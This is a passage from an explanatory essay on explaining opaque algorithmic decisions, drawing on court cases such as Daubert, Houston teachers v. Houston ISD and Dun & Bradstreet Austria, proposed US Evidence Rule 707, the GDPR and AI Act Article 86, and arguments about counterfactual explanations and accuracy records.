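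A more modest version of the comparison would survive even if the network were essentially opaque. People may rely on a network's output, as they may rely on an expert's, when trustworthy people have shown that it is reliable in the conditions where it will be used, and when the missing services of peers either matter little or have an adequate substitute. AlphaFold2 meets these conditions for many proteins. The reasons behind its predictions matter less because a protein, unlike a person, can't be wronged, and a drug designed around a wrong prediction will usually fail in later tests. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) defends Sam Baron's similar claim that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable AI system if they have a sound inductive basis for doing so.

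The comparison also holds for a network paired with a competent human reader, provided the reader actually judges the evidence. It is stronger than the comparison for the network alone, because the reader's colleagues can check the reader. But it weakens as readers accept more outputs without looking at the evidence, or as networks get better at finding what readers cannot see.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, suggests keeping the analogy as a model that treats AI systems as if they gave testimony, without claiming that they do. Scientists use models this way when they ignore friction to work out how a ball rolls down a slope. The expert model is useful for asking who tested a system, whether its errors are independent of other sources, and who gains if people believe it. It is misleading if it leads people to assume that someone can go through the reasons for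 a system's output.

The analogy is weakest for decisions about loans, jobs and parole. An improper consideration can make such a decision wrong even if the prediction behind it is accurate, and the person affected may need to contest it within days. A network would need an audit that could examine the individual case, and a person with the authority and evidence to change the result. Without these, a good record is a reason to expect the network to be right about most applicants, but it doesn't give a rejected applicant the review of their case that a loan officer's colleague could provide.

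## What difference does it make to a person who is owed reasons for a decision?

A rejected loan applicant usually can't judge the bank's scoring model, but a specialist may be able to do it for them. A statistician might go through the calculation, or a lawyer might notice a consideration that the bank isn't allowed to use. This works only if somebody can follow the bank's reasoning. Courts faced a version of this problem long before AI, whenever an expert gave evidence that judges and jurors couldn't assess themselves.

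### Experts in court

In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), two families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused their children's birth defects. The US Supreme Court told federal judges to admit scientific testimony only if it rests on reliable methods. It suggested that they consider whether the method can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its error rate, what standards govern its use, and whether the field accepts it. Reviewers have to follow the expert's reasoning, but a judge can learn an error rate without anyone following it.

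In General Electric v. Joiner (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed PCBs, chemicals found in the equipment he had worked on. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after being injected with massive doses. The mice had a different kind of cancer, and the electrician's exposure was far smaller. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the testimony, holding that judges need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's *ipse dixit* (Latin for "he himself said it"). In Tymoczko's story, "Simon says" is an ipse dixit. Once the other side had attacked the testimony, the judge could see the gap between the mice and the electrician without being a toxicologist.

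Official guidance from 2000 tells experts who rely mainly on experience to explain how that experience leads to their conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis for the conclusion, and how they applied it to the facts. A chick sexer who had no idea how he decided would struggle to do this, however accurate he was.

### Machine output without a witness

These requirements are now in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which covers witnesses. If an expert witness relies on an AI program, the judge can examine that reliance. But a party might offer the program's output directly, or through a technician who only ran the program. Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. Its original wording, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would require "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to satisfy Rule 702 if that rule would apply to the same evidence from a witness.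 It exempted the output of basic scientific instruments.

Rule 707 is not in force. As Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee that drafted it decided in May 2026 not to send it forward. It rewrote the rule for further study instead. In the new draft, which covers "artificial intelligence" rather than everything machine-generated, the party offering the evidence must show that it

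- will help the judge or jury,
- has sufficient facts or data behind it,
- comes from reliable principles and methods, and
- reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

Ordinarily that party would have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof. The other side would have to get reasonable notice.

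The committee planned to hear from technology experts in the autumn, and LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* mentions an October symposium on whether the rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date for any version more than three years away. That may be optimistic, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are getting closer to shelving the judiciary's AI rules project.

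The draft is still informative, because the committee's explanatory note covers systems that nobody can explain. Under the note, the judge should usually find that the party relying on such a system has not shown the method to be reliable. But the party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the developers trained the system and by proving, for example with validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes. So a low error rate could take the place of an explanation, as reliabilists would want. The judge would also consider whether the training data represent the relevant population, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have had access to the system.

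The note says that inexplicable systems can "sometimes" result when a machine learns to program itself. That is an odd description of an ordinary deep network, since its developers never write its rule. If judges applied the note literally, they could admit most evidence from deep networks only through validation studies.

A trial, unlike a bank's decision, has the safeguard of an opponent with a lawyer and a motive to find the flaws. Even so, Furman's committee was uneasy that nobody can cross-examine a program, and suggested that judges warn jurors not to assume machine output is reliable.

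### Teachers who could not check their scores

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with a program licensed from the software company SAS. The program compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the state average. It then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone might move it:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{value-added score}}{\text{standard error}}$$

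An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. If the standard error is 1.5, a score of −2.98 gives an index of −1.99 and a score of −3.02 gives −2.01, so a difference of 0.04 in the score can move a teacher into that category. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract, and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

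The teachers' union sued, and the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct (Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD, *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion*, 2017). SAS treated its software as a trade secret and would not show it even to the district, which did not check the scores either. The district conceded that a teacher would not be able to reproduce a score. If someone did find a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because that would mean paying for a new analysis of every teacher, which might change everyone else's score.

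The court relied on a 1982 case, Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration. Two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs after laboratory tests found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them tested again. They could question the laboratory's director about its methods, but the appeal court held that this was not enough without a chance to test the particular samples. Neither the controllers nor most teachers could have done the checking themselves, but both groups had lost the chance to hire someone who could.

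The obstacle in Houston was secrecy. The teachers' expert testified that the scores would remain a "black box" without the equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions. But people at SAS had written all of these, and other statisticians could read them. Full disclosure, together with the test results of the other teachers' students, would have let an outsider recalculate a score and judge the assumptions behind it. Partial disclosure would not have been enough, because the expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could and still failed to reproduce the scores.

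The court held that if a public body's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret protected, and it did not order disclosure. The court was only refusing to throw out the teachers' claim before trial, so this was not a final judgment. AFT, the national teachers' union, reports that the district then settled, agreeing to restrict its use of value-added scores and to pay $237,000 for legal fees and expenses.

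Suppose the district had used a deep network and published every parameter. A statistician could rerun the network on the same data and confirm that the teacher's index was −2.01. This would meet the court's narrow definition of accuracy, that properly working software had calculated the score correctly from the right data. But the statistician could not read through the network's assumptions and object to one of them.

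| What a specialist could check for the teacher | Secret formula | Disclosed formula | Disclosed network that nobody can survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the program use the right data? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did it calculate the score correctly? | No | Yes | Yes, by running it again |
| Would different data have changed the score? | No | Yes | Yes, by experiment |
| Are its reasons for the score good ones? | No | Yes | Only for influences that someone thinks to test |

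Disclosure therefore helps even when a network is essentially opaque. Without it, nobody outside the company could run any of these checks.

### A refusal over ten euros a month

European law puts more weight on explanation. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a European Court of Justice case, began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because a credit-scoring company's automated assessment had rated her a bad risk. When she asked why, the company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

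The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions like this. An Austrian court appointed an expert to work out what information CK needed. The expert's list included the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her on each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the answer. The court then asked the European Court of Justice whether the GDPR required that much disclosure.

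The Court held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the law. The company must explain even if its calculations are complicated. CK must be able to understand which of her data it used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. The purpose is to let her challenge the decision, which she can't do properly without knowing the reasons for it.

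This is close to the distinction between process and reasons, since a full list of a network's multiplications would not satisfy the Court.

If a company thinks that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the Court requires it to give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A judge, or an expert the judge appoints, can therefore examine a formula that CK never sees. This arrangement would have suited the Houston teachers, but it works only if the protected material can explain the decision. A judge who received the parameters of a network that nobody can survey would know no more about why CK was refused than CK did.

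What happens then is unclear. One could read the judgment as forbidding lenders to make automated decisions with such a network, because they can't state the principles it applied and its complexity doesn't excuse them from doing so. But the Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, and a lender can do that for any network it can run.

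Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that a high-risk AI system played in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act includes credit assessment and decisions about hiring and dismissal among its high-risk uses. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 also applies when a person makes the decision using the system's output. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. A bank might try to comply by explaining that a credit score counted for half of its decision, without explaining the score.

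Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. The proposal covered the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, but not Article 86 itself. With that rule postponed, it is doubtful whether anyone could rely on Article 86 in the meantime.

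### Why anyone would be owed an explanation

A legal right may exist for poor reasons, so it is worth asking what justifies this one. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, offers a moral argument that applies to bureaucracies as well as algorithms. It begins with what she calls informed self-advocacy, a person's ability to look after their own interests within an institution. People need to be able to influence its rules, plan their lives around them, and get mistakes put right. The argument runs roughly as follows:

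1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when they deal with powerful institutions that they can't realistically avoid.
2. Complicated rules and opaque algorithms threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost, meaning one that nobody could reasonably reject.
5. People therefore have a right to explanations from these institutions.

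The third premise matters most for opaque AI, because auditors can find evidence of unfairness without being able to explain a decision. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this information to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most applicants don't have a father who could do this. Someone who learns that an employer turned them down because of their credit score, for instance, probably won't know that the employer was using it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one. They need to hear why the employer thought the score was relevant.

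Vredenburgh proposes that free experts could help to provide explanations. But an expert who knew only that Behm had scored "red" would also have been guessing about the employer's reasons, so the example doesn't clearly show that people need lawyers more than explanations.

She asks only for explanations in terms of general rules, not for every detail. Her example is an Australian government program that looked for people who had received too much in benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so people with seasonal work appeared to have income in fortnights when they had earned little or nothing. Many received demands for money they did not owe. Anyone who is told the averaging rule can see what is wrong with it without reading the code.

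For deep networks, Vredenburgh suggests that programmers could build a simpler model with explicit rules and test whether it gives the same answers. This is the weakest part of her case if networks are essentially opaque. Suppose the simple model agrees with the network on 95% of 10,000 applicants. For the other 500, its rules imply the opposite of the network's decision, so they can't explain it. For the rest, the two models may give the same answer for different reasons, as Koskinen warned. Vredenburgh accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful to the people who get them.

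Other philosophers doubt that the right exists. *No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases, and for most of the things people might mean by it, there is no such right. If the argument from self-advocacy is sound, though, anyone who wants to use an essentially opaque network in an institution that people can't avoid has to offer something else that protects the same interest. The main candidates are counterfactuals and a good record.

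### Would a counterfactual be enough?

A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have led to a different decision, such as "had your income been €2,000 higher, you would have got the loan." Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed these explanations in 2018 as a way to explain automated decisions without opening the black box. If x is the applicant's data and f is the program, the task is to find the most similar data x′ that would have got a yes:

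$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = \text{approve}$$

Here d measures how different the two sets of data are. Someone has to choose this measure, for example by deciding how much extra income counts the same as another year in the same job.

The best argument for counterfactuals is that the lender can make sure each one is true by running the program, even when nobody can survey it. A written explanation from a language model is not guaranteed to be true. Counterfactuals can also help an applicant discover that the bank recorded her income wrongly, or that she is close to the threshold and should apply again after a pay rise.

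The case against them is that a true counterfactual can conceal the consideration that the applicant would most want to challenge. Suppose, with amounts in thousands of euros, that a program approves a loan when

$$\text{income} - 0.5 \times \text{debts} - 6p \ge 25$$

where p is 1 for applicants from certain postcodes and 0 for everyone else. An applicant from one of those postcodes earns 34 and owes 10, so her total is 34 − 5 − 6 = 23 and the program refuses her. Each of these statements is then true:

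- With €2,000 more income, she would have got the loan.
- With €4,000 less debt, she would have got the loan.
- With a different postcode, she would have got the loan.

A bank that gave her only the first statement would be telling the truth, but she would try to earn more without learning that an otherwise identical applicant from another postcode got the money. An auditor could discover the third statement even if the program were a deep network, but only if they thought to change the postcode and check the result.

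A counterfactual also doesn't explain why a factor should count. It implies that more income would have helped, but not that income is a good guide to whether people repay. Vredenburgh distinguishes her proposal from counterfactuals about a model for a related reason. She thinks people need to know what generally causes the outcome the lender cares about, such as repayment, in order to plan their lives. The program may refuse the applicant again if she changes jobs to earn the extra €2,000 and it also considers how long she has been in the job.

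Counterfactuals therefore work fairly well for planning and help correct some factual errors. They are much less useful to someone who suspects the decision was unfair, unless an independent specialist chooses which counterfactuals to test.

### Would a good record be enough?

The other option is to tell the applicant that nobody can explain the decision, but that the network is more accurate than any alternative. The best argument for this is that, before applying, a creditworthy person who doesn't know whether they will be wrongly refused has good reason to prefer the network. Suppose, with invented figures, that the network wrongly refuses 3% of creditworthy applicants, and that loan officers or a readable program would wrongly refuse 6%. Among 10,000 creditworthy applicants, the network would refuse 300 instead of 600. If a right to explanation rules out the network, 300 more people go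 without a loan so that the bank can give everyone its reasons. Under Vredenburgh's own test, the right must impose a burden that nobody could reasonably reject, and those 300 people might well reject it.

The reply is that the people who are owed reasons are those the network has already refused. Its record gives each of the 300 people it wrongly refused grounds to think it was probably right about them, but no way to show that it was wrong. The American cases fit this reply well. In Houston, the court rejected the teachers' claim that the scores were irrational, because one of their own experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results, and the Constitution lets governments use imprecise tools. But the court still held that teachers needed a way to find errors in their own scores. In Banks, the general reliability of drug tests did not make up for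 the missing samples.

In both cases, though, the complaint was about errors of measurement or calculation, and a disclosed network would allow checks for those. The cases show that a court can accept a record for the whole group and still demand a check of the individual case, but they don't establish that a person must also be able to examine the reasoning. Draft Rule 707 gives more weight to a low error rate, but it concerns whether a jury may hear the evidence. The opposing party can still dispute that evidence, and the jury can reject it.

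The network's accuracy is a good reason for the bank to use it, but a poor answer to the loan applicant's complaint. A better answer may be to have a person decide her case again. The GDPR already gives people who face certain automated decisions the right to human intervention. A loan officer could set the score aside, look at her income and debts, and give reasons that another officer could assess. The officer's decision would replace the network's, though she would never find out why the network refused her.

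This works only if the officer has enough evidence to decide without the score and is free to disagree with it. The Houston teachers alleged that their supervisors could not give independent classroom ratings, because the district expected them to align the ratings with the value-added scores. The district denied having such a policy, and the court found enough evidence on both sides to leave the question open.
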